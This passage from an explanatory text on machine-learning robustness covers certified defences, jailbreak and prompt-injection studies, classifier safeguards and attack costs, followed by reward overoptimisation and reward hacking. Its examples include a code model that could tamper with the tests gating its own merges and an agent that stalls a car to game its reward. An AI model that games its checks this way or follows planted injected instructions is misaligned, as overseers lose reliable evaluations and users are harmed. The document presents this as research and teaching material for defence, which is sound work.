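Another method, randomised smoothing, works on larger networks. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and returns the answer the model gives most often. A small change to the input changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the winning answer has a share p of the votes, no change shorter than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and length means the square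 root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the limit is about 1.16, which for a 784-pixel image is a change of about 0.04 in every pixel. Since p is estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, and certifying one answer can take thousands of runs of the model.

A developer can use attacks and certificates together to estimate a range for a model's real accuracy under the allowed changes. If known attacks fail on 60% of test images and certificates cover 40%, that accuracy is between 40% and 60%. A certificate covers only the input it was calculated for, and the certified answer may still be wrong.

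### What the allowed changes leave out

Both methods protect against changes in S, but not necessarily against any others. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 2018 nobody had broken it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues instead let an attacker change the background by any amount as long as the digit stayed clear, and accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew lines at random angles across the images, without using any knowledge of the network, and typically needed six tries to cause an error. A mathematical proof of robustness to changes of up to 0.3 would not have helped, because these changes were larger.

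More than fifty papers had used rules like the original one, in which the attacker receives a random image and may alter it only slightly. Many justified these rules with the example of someone subtly altering a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that such a person could knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with a missing sign.

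An attacker can also submit ordinary inputs, unchanged, until the model gets one wrong. Many published defences raised the error rate on ordinary inputs, which made this attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that one should assume a defence that raises this error rate makes a system less secure.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed on this point. He thought the number of errors mattered less than whether attackers could find them easily, repeat them reliably and use them on several models. He preferred to estimate how often an attacker would be present. In one comparison, a defended model was worth its loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That calculation weights all errors equally, but a back door in payroll software can cost a company more than hundreds of accidental bugs. If errors caused by attackers were weighted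 more heavily, the defended model would be worthwhile at a much lower rate of attack.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Attackers of language models can usually write almost any text, so a guarantee about small changes to a given input covers very little of the danger. In a jailbreak, a user writes an input that gets the model to do something its developer meant it to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model will read on someone else's behalf, such as a web page or an email.

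The largest public test of such attacks by mid-2025 took place in March and April of that year. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 language models from leading developers. The models acted as agents, using tools to carry out tasks, but the tools and the 44 scenarios were simulated. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded.

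That is a success rate of about 3.4% per attempt, yet attackers repeatedly broke every model on every kind of behaviour they targeted. Planted instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks made in direct conversation with the model. An agent that reads strangers' documents is therefore at greater risk from those documents than from its users.

The organisers then ran 4,700 of the strongest attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With one attack per behaviour, models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of behaviours, and with 10 to 100 attacks, most models failed on nearly all of them. Because the organisers picked attacks that had already worked, these figures measure how well attacks transfer between models, not how quickly a newcomer would find one. More capable models were not consistently more resistant.

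The best-defended models have become harder to break. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, an expert broke the older model in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The newer one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. AISI had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

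Two models are too few to establish a trend, and biological misuse is among the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies, who leads AISI's team of test attackers, attributes the gains to developers' investment in defences. Some later models seem to have better protection in other areas too. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) reports that the same team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Expert hours may not remain a good measure, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

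### Screening conversations with classifiers

Some of the increase in effort comes from separate models that monitor the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's version. One classifier checks the user's messages and another checks the model's answers, and either can stop the exchange. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow.

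Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the earlier system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. They then built and tested three replacements, again covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Human testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a high-risk weakness if it got more than five of them answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

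| System | Computation compared with the earlier design | High-risk weaknesses found / attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt for comparison | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

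Reading the question and answer together helps because an answer can look harmless when separated from its question. This took more compute, so the next design used a small classifier to screen all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. The final system replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple calculation on numbers the protected model already produces while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. It also makes somewhat different mistakes from the larger classifier, so combining their scores catches more attacks than either does alone.

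The fall in cost is clear, but the gain in robustness between the first and last rows is less certain. Even if the final system were no better than the earlier design, testers making 198,000 attempts would find at most one weakness about 12% of the time. The questions and payment rules also differed for some of the systems. In about 1,700 hours of work, no tester found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Testers in the paid programme had also failed to find such an attack on the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the programme succeeded with automated tools and substantial effort.

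Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks on the earlier design lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

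Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks. This takes little effort and makes results easy to compare, but it mainly shows whether the defence stops attacks designed for other systems. A real attacker will look at the new defence and adapt the attack to it.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. They tailored automated searches to each defence, gave the searches plenty of computing power, and ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. For most of the defences, more than 90% of attacks succeeded. Two defences that rely on carefully worded instructions to the model had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, but the tailored search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time.

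Training on known attacks did not solve the problem either. Several of the 12 defences used it, and none of the 12 withstood the adapted attacks. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 earlier defences for image classifiers that later researchers also found to be weaker than first reported. They suggest checking whether a defence appears to do better against an attacker with more knowledge or freedom than against one with less. The stronger attacker can always imitate the weaker one, so such a result means the testers have not searched hard enough.

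### The cost of finding a failure

Testers with enough time have broken almost every system, so knowing that a system can be broken is rarely informative. A success rate is not much more informative. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the company that hosted the 2025 competition, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards on chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If tries were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. An automated attack would not take long to make that many tries, although some combinations of request and attack succeed much less often than the average suggests.

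The number of tries is also a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because one try may take far more computation than another. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) therefore measures the computation an attack uses. Within a single model, the amount needed varied by up to a factor of about five between categories of harm, and further stages of safety training did not always raise it. An attacker will choose the method that needs the least computation, so a developer needs to know the minimum for each kind of harm as well as the average.

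For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker would pay to find one jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across all subjects and $24 for hacking alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

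The average cost of a jailbreak can be far below the cost of finding the first one. Suppose testers spend $10,000 and find 100 jailbreaks, an average of $100 each. If the jailbreaks are unrelated, an attacker can expect to find a first one for about $100. If they are all small variations on one idea that the testers reached late in the search, the first may have cost nearly $10,000. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report behind the ranking, therefore estimates the cost of the first jailbreak. Its automated judge missed 21 of 85 Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had marked as successful attacks, so that model may be even cheaper to break than it appears. All the prices also assume an attacker who doesn't learn, but for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

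Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not measure cost. They assume an attacker with ample computing power, as is standard in computer security, and argue that a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day should not count as secure in the way that encryption is. They are right that $14,000 would not stop a well-funded group, but it may stop a person acting alone. A developer who knows the figure can compare it with what the attackers in the threat model can afford. Reporting only that a model is "broken" would not distinguish the model that cost $58 to break from one that costs thousands of dollars.

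The cost of an attack also depends on protection outside the model. If each disguised fault costs the hostile contributor five cents to produce and submit, the 10,000 tries from the opening example cost $500. If the company closes an account after its first rejected back door, every further try requires a new identity. At $20 per convincing identity, the same 10,000 tries cost about $200,000, although the reviewer still misses one disguised fault in 10,000.

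## Whether distribution shift and malicious input are one problem

Some researchers regard malicious input as an extreme case of distribution shift, so that one explanation and one remedy would cover both. Their argument has four steps:

1. An attacker who chooses the inputs gives the model a new input distribution, the one on which it does worst.
2. The model fails there because it relies on superficial patterns, which predict the right answer in the training data but have little to do with it.
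3. The same reliance causes failures under ordinary shift, when those patterns change for other reasons.
4. A method that stops models from relying on superficial patterns would therefore protect against both.

The best-known evidence that attacks exploit such patterns comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A published response called their hypothesis a special case of a principle that researchers on distribution shift already accepted. It described attacks as the result of a worst-case analysis of shift. On this view, attackers will always find errors in a model that can't cope with shift in general.

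### How an attacker differs from a changed environment

The claim that an attacker creates a new distribution is correct, and Owotogbe and colleagues also count shifts that an attacker causes. It even has an exact mathematical form. Suppose Q contains every possible distribution over the allowed inputs, including those that put all their weight on a single input. Then

max over q in Q of E_q[loss(x)] = max over x of loss(x)

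because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. Distributionally robust optimisation over this Q is then the same as preparing for the worst input.

But no developer prepares for every shift. A new hospital or an old payroll system supplies one particular distribution, which stays the same while the developer adapts to it, whereas an attacker's distribution depends on the model and changes with it.

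Suppose the code reviewer misses 40% of faults in formatting changes, 30% in configuration files and 5% elsewhere. If a new team submits many formatting changes, the company can retrain the reviewer on them, and the miss rate for that team might fall from 40% to 5%. A hostile contributor who had been hiding faults in formatting changes would switch to configuration files and still get 30% of them through.

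Other remedies work only against attackers. If the reviewer misses one disguised fault in 10,000, a contributor who gets 10,000 tries has a 63% chance of getting a fault through. Limiting the contributor to 100 tries lowers that chance to 1% without changing the model. The same limit doesn't help the company that took over the payroll system, because its programmers submit each change once and the reviewer still catches only 77.5% of their faults.

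A practical way to tell distribution shift from malicious input is to ask whether the inputs would change if the model improved.

### What attacks exploit

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any number f(x) that one can calculate from an input, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it stays useful after the worst allowed change:

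E[min over δ in S of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition helps a model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change. A faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of cats might be such a feature.

To test whether attacks use these features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered training images until a standard model put each one in a wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. In the stricter version, the wrong class depended on the true one, so all cats, for instance, received the same wrong label. Anything a person could see in the images therefore pointed to the wrong answer. A new model trained only on these images still classified 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. With randomly chosen wrong classes it reached 63.3%, and normal training gave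 95.3%. The alterations must have contained patterns that also help classify ordinary images.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that visible features could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the result with random classes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the stricter version avoids this problem because visible features there work against the model.

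A more serious objection is that some attacks exploit no useful pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, searched for alterations that would fool one model but not ten others trained on the same data. These alterations fooled the chosen model 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained one 0.8% of the time. A standard attack fooled the freshly trained model 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with images altered this way, the new model classified only 2.5% of ordinary images correctly. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that such attacks exist but argued that fixing a model's bugs would not be enough, because attackers could still exploit the useful but fragile patterns.

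Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured how common the two causes are. They attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10 and checked whether each successful attack also changed the output of four copies trained from different random starting points. If an attack hardly changed the copies' output, they counted it as a bug of that one network. They then repeated the test on a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for finding a model whose loss stays low when its weights change slightly.

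| Largest change to a pixel (full range 255) | Bugs among successful attacks, standard training | Bugs among successful attacks, sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Bugs account for most successful attacks only when the attacker is limited to very small changes. Sharpness-aware training made bugs rarer, but it did not increase the smallest change an attacker needed to manipulate the patterns that all the copies shared. Adversarial training made that minimum about four times as large. So even among attacks on images, a remedy for one cause can have no effect on the other. The exact percentages depend on how one separates the two causes, since Crawford and colleagues think there is no sharp boundary between them.

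Bugs are also evidence against the claim that the same weakness causes failures under ordinary shift. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped, rotated or recoloured images altered to exploit bugs, the network gave the right answer again for about 86% of them. About 95% of standard attacks still fooled the network after the same changes. Ordinary photographs vary in these ways all the time, so failures from bugs probably seldom occur unless someone searches for them.

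The shared patterns may also be narrower than the argument needs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on images that contained only fragile patterns, using four training methods, three of which learn without labels. With the least successful method, the models reached 31% of the accuracy that the same method achieved on normal images, compared with 79% for robust patterns. The fragile patterns therefore seem to be shortcuts for learning from labelled images more than general properties of the images.

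### When training against attacks makes shift worse

If one weakness caused both problems, adversarial training should make ordinary shift less harmful. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) tested this on 20 image networks adversarially trained on ImageNet. All 20 were less accurate than standard networks on ordinary test images. Given that lower starting point, they lost no more accuracy than expected on images with added blur or noise, but more than expected on photographs of household objects in unusual positions and surroundings.

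Some adversarially trained networks depended more on backgrounds than standard networks did. When Moayeri and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from random classes instead of the object's own class, one adversarially trained network lost 18.9% of its accuracy, while its standard counterpart lost 9.7%. The drop was larger than the standard network's for nine of the ten networks trained against attacks that limit the total change to an image, but for only five of the ten trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

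A small example shows why both the effect and the exception occur. Suppose two models each compute a weighted sum of two features, an animal's shape and its background, and both features are +1 for a cat in the training data. Model A gives shape a weight of 1 and ignores the background. Model B gives each feature a weight of 0.5. Both output 1 for an ordinary cat.

If an attacker can move the two features by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, the attacker can lower A's total by ε, but B's by only ε × √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71ε. Adversarial training therefore favours B. If a cat later appears on a background typical of dogs, A's total is still 1, while B's is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which favours neither class. If the attacker could instead change each feature by up to ε, both totals could fall by ε, and using the background would help against the attack only if its signal were stronger than the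 shape's.

Relying on a superficial pattern can even make a model harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that usually matched the class. Networks trained on images with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate under attack, as long as the test images had the same link.

But the trade-off doesn't always occur. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied simple linear classifiers on artificial data with two features. One feature always indicated the right class, and the other usually agreed with it in the training data but was uninformative in the test data. They trained a classifier, altered the data slightly to worsen its predictions, and trained a second classifier on the altered data.

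The second classifier did worse than the first after the shift when the unreliable feature separated the classes more cleanly than the reliable one and nearly always matched the right answer in training. With a limit on the change to each feature, it could do better than the first if the unreliable feature matched the right answer only moderately often, or if the reliable feature separated the classes more cleanly. Standard adversarial training gave similar results. Wang and colleagues tested only artificial data, and note that it is hard to measure how cleanly a feature separates classes in real data. A developer therefore can't yet use their result to predict whether adversarial training will help or harm a real system after a shift.

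### The search for a common remedy

A model that is robust to a small set of changes may still fail on inputs outside that set, as the attacks on the digit classifier's background showed. The same holds for ordinary shift. The response that linked attacks to shift reported that adversarial training lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%, and it therefore recommended testing models on a much wider range of changes. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that small pixel changes are a very small part of what matters. People can thus accept that the two problems share a cause without expecting adversarial training on small changes to solve both.

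*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) keeps the worst-case objective but changes the set of inputs. Its method first learns from data how images vary naturally, then trains against the worst of those variations. For example, one learned variation might add snow to a photograph taken in clear weather, and training could then search for the snow that causes the most errors. This applies a method developed to defend against attacks to ordinary distribution shift, but it covers only the kinds of variation the developer has data on, and an attacker can use others.

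For language models, the evidence is thinner. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, tried two remedies on both problems. One, designed for attacks, makes the model look for suspicious wording and clean it up before answering. The other, designed for shift, makes it rewrite unfamiliar text to resemble familiar examples. With the model Llama-2-13b, each did better on the problem it was not designed for:

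| Llama-2-13b | Accuracy on altered prompts | Accuracy on shop reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 77.4% | 75.7% |
| Remedy for attacks | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| Remedy for shift | 80.9% | 75.2% |

Neither remedy helped consistently across models and tests. Scores on distribution shift and malicious input rose together for Mixtral, moved in opposite directions for Llama-2-13b and were unrelated for Llama-2-7b. Yang and colleagues used only two test sets for each problem, and one of the sets had 100 cases. The models are also old. The attacks came from fixed collections, so the results don't show how well either remedy would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

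### Three borderline cases

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents 7,500 clear, unaltered photographs that researchers downloaded and selected because two versions of a standard network got them wrong. A different network, which played no part in the selection, got only about 2% of them right, while people got about 90% right.

Someone who meets such a photograph by chance faces distribution shift, and the methods that helped were remedies for shift. Pretraining on about ten times as many images raised one network's accuracy from 2.2% to 11.4%, whereas adversarial training lowered it from the same 2.2% to 1.7%. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, reached 54% with a system that first locates the object, which reduces the influence of the background.

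Someone who picks such a photograph to get a banned picture past a filter is supplying malicious input, even without changing a pixel. The researchers' automatic selection kept 8,925 of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, or about one in nine. An attacker could repeat the selection against any improved model, so the operator would also need to limit how many pictures one person can test.

Spam that changes to evade a filter is malicious input, although its changes in wording from month to month look like ordinary drift. Senders change the wording because the filter blocks the old version, so retraining on recent spam helps only until they find a new one that gets through. Suppose this search takes two days, and the new wording then works until the next retraining. If the provider retrains 30 days after each new wording appears, spam gets through on 30 days out of 32. Retraining after one day reduces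 this to one day in three. If the provider also limits test messages so that the search takes 20 days, spam gets through on one day in 21.

Legitimate mail also changes, for instance when a delivery company redesigns its notices. That is distribution shift, and retraining is enough, because the company isn't redesigning them to defeat the filter.

Suppose a programmer pastes a block of unusual symbols into a comment, and the code-review model then approves everything below it. The programmer wanted a proper review and won't look for another trigger once the company fixes this one. This failure is therefore distribution shift, and the company can add such comments to the training data or send them to a human reviewer.

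The company might reasonably leave the fault alone if such accidents are rare enough, but if its threat model includes someone who could use the symbols deliberately, it should fix the fault at once and search for variations on it.

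## Robustness to growth in the system's own capability

Tests with a rare programming language or a disguised fault show how one fixed model handles new inputs. But developers also replace the model, and they usually keep much of the safety method around it, such as the reward model that scores its outputs or the rules about which actions need human approval. The method then has to work on a more capable system than the one they designed it for.

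Suppose a company lets a code-writing model merge its own changes once they pass a set of automated tests. The model has never altered the tests, because it doesn't know how to get into the server that holds them. The safeguard works, and trials with new languages or hostile inputs may confirm this. It stops working when the company installs a model that can get into the server, even though the tasks are the same and nobody has attacked the system. In Freiesleben and Grote's four-part definition, capability is the modifier here, and the domain is the range of capability over which the safeguard has to work.

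### Scaling up, scaling down and relative scale

The usual vocabulary comes from *Robustness to Scale* (Garrabrant, 2018), a short post on a forum for alignment researchers. The post argues that a design for an AI system should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when capabilities change, and it distinguishes three forms of this robustness.

A design is robust to scaling up, or to growth in capability, if it doesn't depend on the system being too weak to do certain things. In one of Garrabrant's examples, the designers expect a system to do a task in a particular way, but a more capable version finds a disastrous alternative they hadn't thought of. In another, the designers add restrictions so that the best way to reach the objective has a side effect they like. The company's tests are a restriction of this kind, since passing them normally requires working code. A capable enough system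 finds a way round the restriction, and the side effect disappears.

A design is robust to scaling down if it doesn't depend on the system being powerful enough. Garrabrant imagines a system that predicts what people would approve of and acts on those predictions. If its predictions are perfect, it takes only actions that people would approve of. A weaker version makes mistakes, which can compound when it chains many predictions together. If errors are independent, a chain of 100 predictions is entirely right about 99% of the time when each prediction is 99.99% accurate, but only about 37% of the time when each is 99% accurate. No design works at every low level of capability, so the realistic aim is for the system to fail harmlessly, for instance by stopping when it is uncertain.

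A design is robust to relative scale, or relative capability, if it doesn't depend on its parts being about equally capable. Suppose one part of a system, the proposer, suggests plans and another, the checker, looks for problems in them. If the proposer improves faster than the checker, it may find plans that score well because they exploit the checker's weaknesses.

Garrabrant accepted that people may have to rely on systems without much of this robustness, and advised them to be careful not to push such systems too far. He was worried because he thought AI was still very early on its growth curve, so large differences in capability could appear quickly.

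### Imagining the objective fully maximised

Garrabrant suggests checking a design for robustness to growth in capability by asking what would happen if the system reached the highest possible value of whatever it is optimising. Suppose the company trains its code-writing model to get as many changes as possible past the reviewer. This design works only while the model is fairly bad at its objective, because careful code is then a good way to get changes approved. At the maximum, the model would submit an endless stream of tiny, pointless edits that no reviewer could fault, or changes tailored to whatever the reviewer overlooks.

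Two years earlier, Yudkowsky (2016) had proposed a similar test in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*. A system passes if it would remain safe, or fail safely, even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome. It doesn't have to remain useful, and pausing to ask a person is enough. Yudkowsky argues that failing the test reveals a general flaw, which may also cause failures in less extreme cases, so the test matters even if sudden omnipotence is unlikely. Similarly, if NASA found that an alignment of four planets would make a rocket's engines explode, its engineers would fix the program even if no such alignment was due for a century.

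Programmers who watch for unexpected gains in power and rely on a pause button assume that gains will come slowly enough for someone to react. Yudkowsky prefers a system that itself detects new capabilities and pauses until a person approves their use. He also prefers a list of permitted plans to a list of forbidden ones, because new options are then off limits by default. Physical barriers remain useful as a second line of defence.

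The test is easiest to apply when the objective is explicit, as with a reward score, but today's language models may have no single objective to maximise. The test also covers only the extreme case, so it doesn't show how much capability a flawed design can tolerate. A company deciding whether to install next month's model needs to know that, and experiments on reward models provide some evidence.

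### Optimising against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a system gets better at finding outputs that a reward model scores highly. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) as the true reward. They used this model to choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices. Finally, they optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked the true reward.

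The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. Raising n strengthens the search without changing the language model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the search has moved the answers from the usual ones. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers y that the optimised system gives, where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of an answer before and after optimisation. For best-of-n it is

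KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that

true reward = d(a − bd)

The true reward starts at zero, and its unit is one standard deviation. The constant a sets how quickly quality improves at first, and b sets how quickly the improvement tails off and reverses. The illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25 give these results:

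| Answers per prompt (n) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, which takes about 150 answers, and returns to zero at d = a/b = 4, which takes about 24 million. Beyond that point, the selected answer is worse on average than a random one, even though the reward model's score is still rising. A developer who tested the design with 150 answers per prompt would find that it worked well and would have no direct evidence that a much stronger search would make it fail.

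Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000 before running the experiment. For reinforcement learning, which repeatedly updates the model, the formula d(a − b log d) fitted better. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the true reward at a given divergence, although this may depend on the training settings.

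Random error in the scores can't explain the decline. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any increase in the score is real improvement, so stronger selection never lowers the true reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length. Strong selection then favours answers so long that extra length no longer helps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives the same explanation, that superficial signs of quality dominate the score outside the training distribution.

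### Larger reward models and larger policies

Larger reward models had smaller values of b. If b halved to 0.125 and a stayed at 1, the peak would move from d = 2 to d = 4, and the true reward there would double to 2. Sampling 24 million answers, which eliminated the whole gain before, would now produce the best result. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance.

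The size of the policy, the model that writes the answers, made less difference. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. Both policies' true reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward was also almost the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster. This suggests that a reward model can work about as well with a stronger policy if the amount of optimisation stays the same. But the comparison covered only two sizes, and none of these models was capable enough to manipulate the reward model actively. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down once models could.

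*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. During training, a weak model checked medical answers against a list of criteria, and a separate panel of judges provided the reference. The panel rated the larger policies higher. The share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate for all three policies.

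Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, did find a difference between policy sizes. They trained policies to write stories, with language models judging pairs of stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others answered at once. The reference scores came from a judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes for stories. With reasoning judges, larger policies reached a higher peak in reference score but declined earlier, near training step 130 for 8 billion parameters and near step 320 for 4 billion. This may be compatible with the result from Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal divergence, which training steps don't measure. But a developer who chose the length of training using the smaller policy would stop training the larger one far too late.

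Accuracy on a fixed test also did not reliably predict how well a judge withstood optimisation. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but policies trained with judges that answered at once reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. When judge and policy both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the policy trained with the other judge peaked at 961. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, and the reference judge answered at once, which may have favoured judges like it. A limited check with a different reference was inconclusive.

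*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. The formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fits these methods well too. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, so greater capability may reduce some of these errors.

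The amount of data limits how much optimisation is worthwhile. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit for a simplified case in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the largest allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is typically about σ√(2 log m) above the average, which gives the term with M. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a divergence limit that grows in line with log(pM). A tighter limit wastes some of the data, while a looser one risks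 letting the trained model exploit the reward model's errors.

This condition is hard to meet for a safety method that has to keep up with growing capability. Supporting twice the divergence roughly squares the number of relevant comparisons a developer needs, for instance from a thousand to a million.

In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable true reward grew roughly in proportion to √(log M). For the smallest reward model, this form had an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for growth proportional to log M and 0.571 for growth proportional to M. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. A 70-billion-parameter model supplied the labels, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. They leave tests with human preferences and policy training to future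 work.

### Strategies that only stronger systems find

Best-of-n selection makes a system search harder among answers it could already give. A more capable system may also find strategies that weaker ones never use. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different sizes in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. They wrote nine deliberately flawed reward functions and compared each with the true objective. For five of the nine, more capable agents did worse on the true objective, and for four of those the drop was sudden.

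In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The true objective was a short average journey time, but the agent was rewarded for the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp and left it there, which earned a higher reward even though the car never arrived. To use invented numbers, if 20 cars on the highway slow from 30 to 27 metres per second to let the car in, and it then travels at the same speed, the average is 27. If it stays on the ramp and the others continue at 30, the average is 600/21, or about 28.6.

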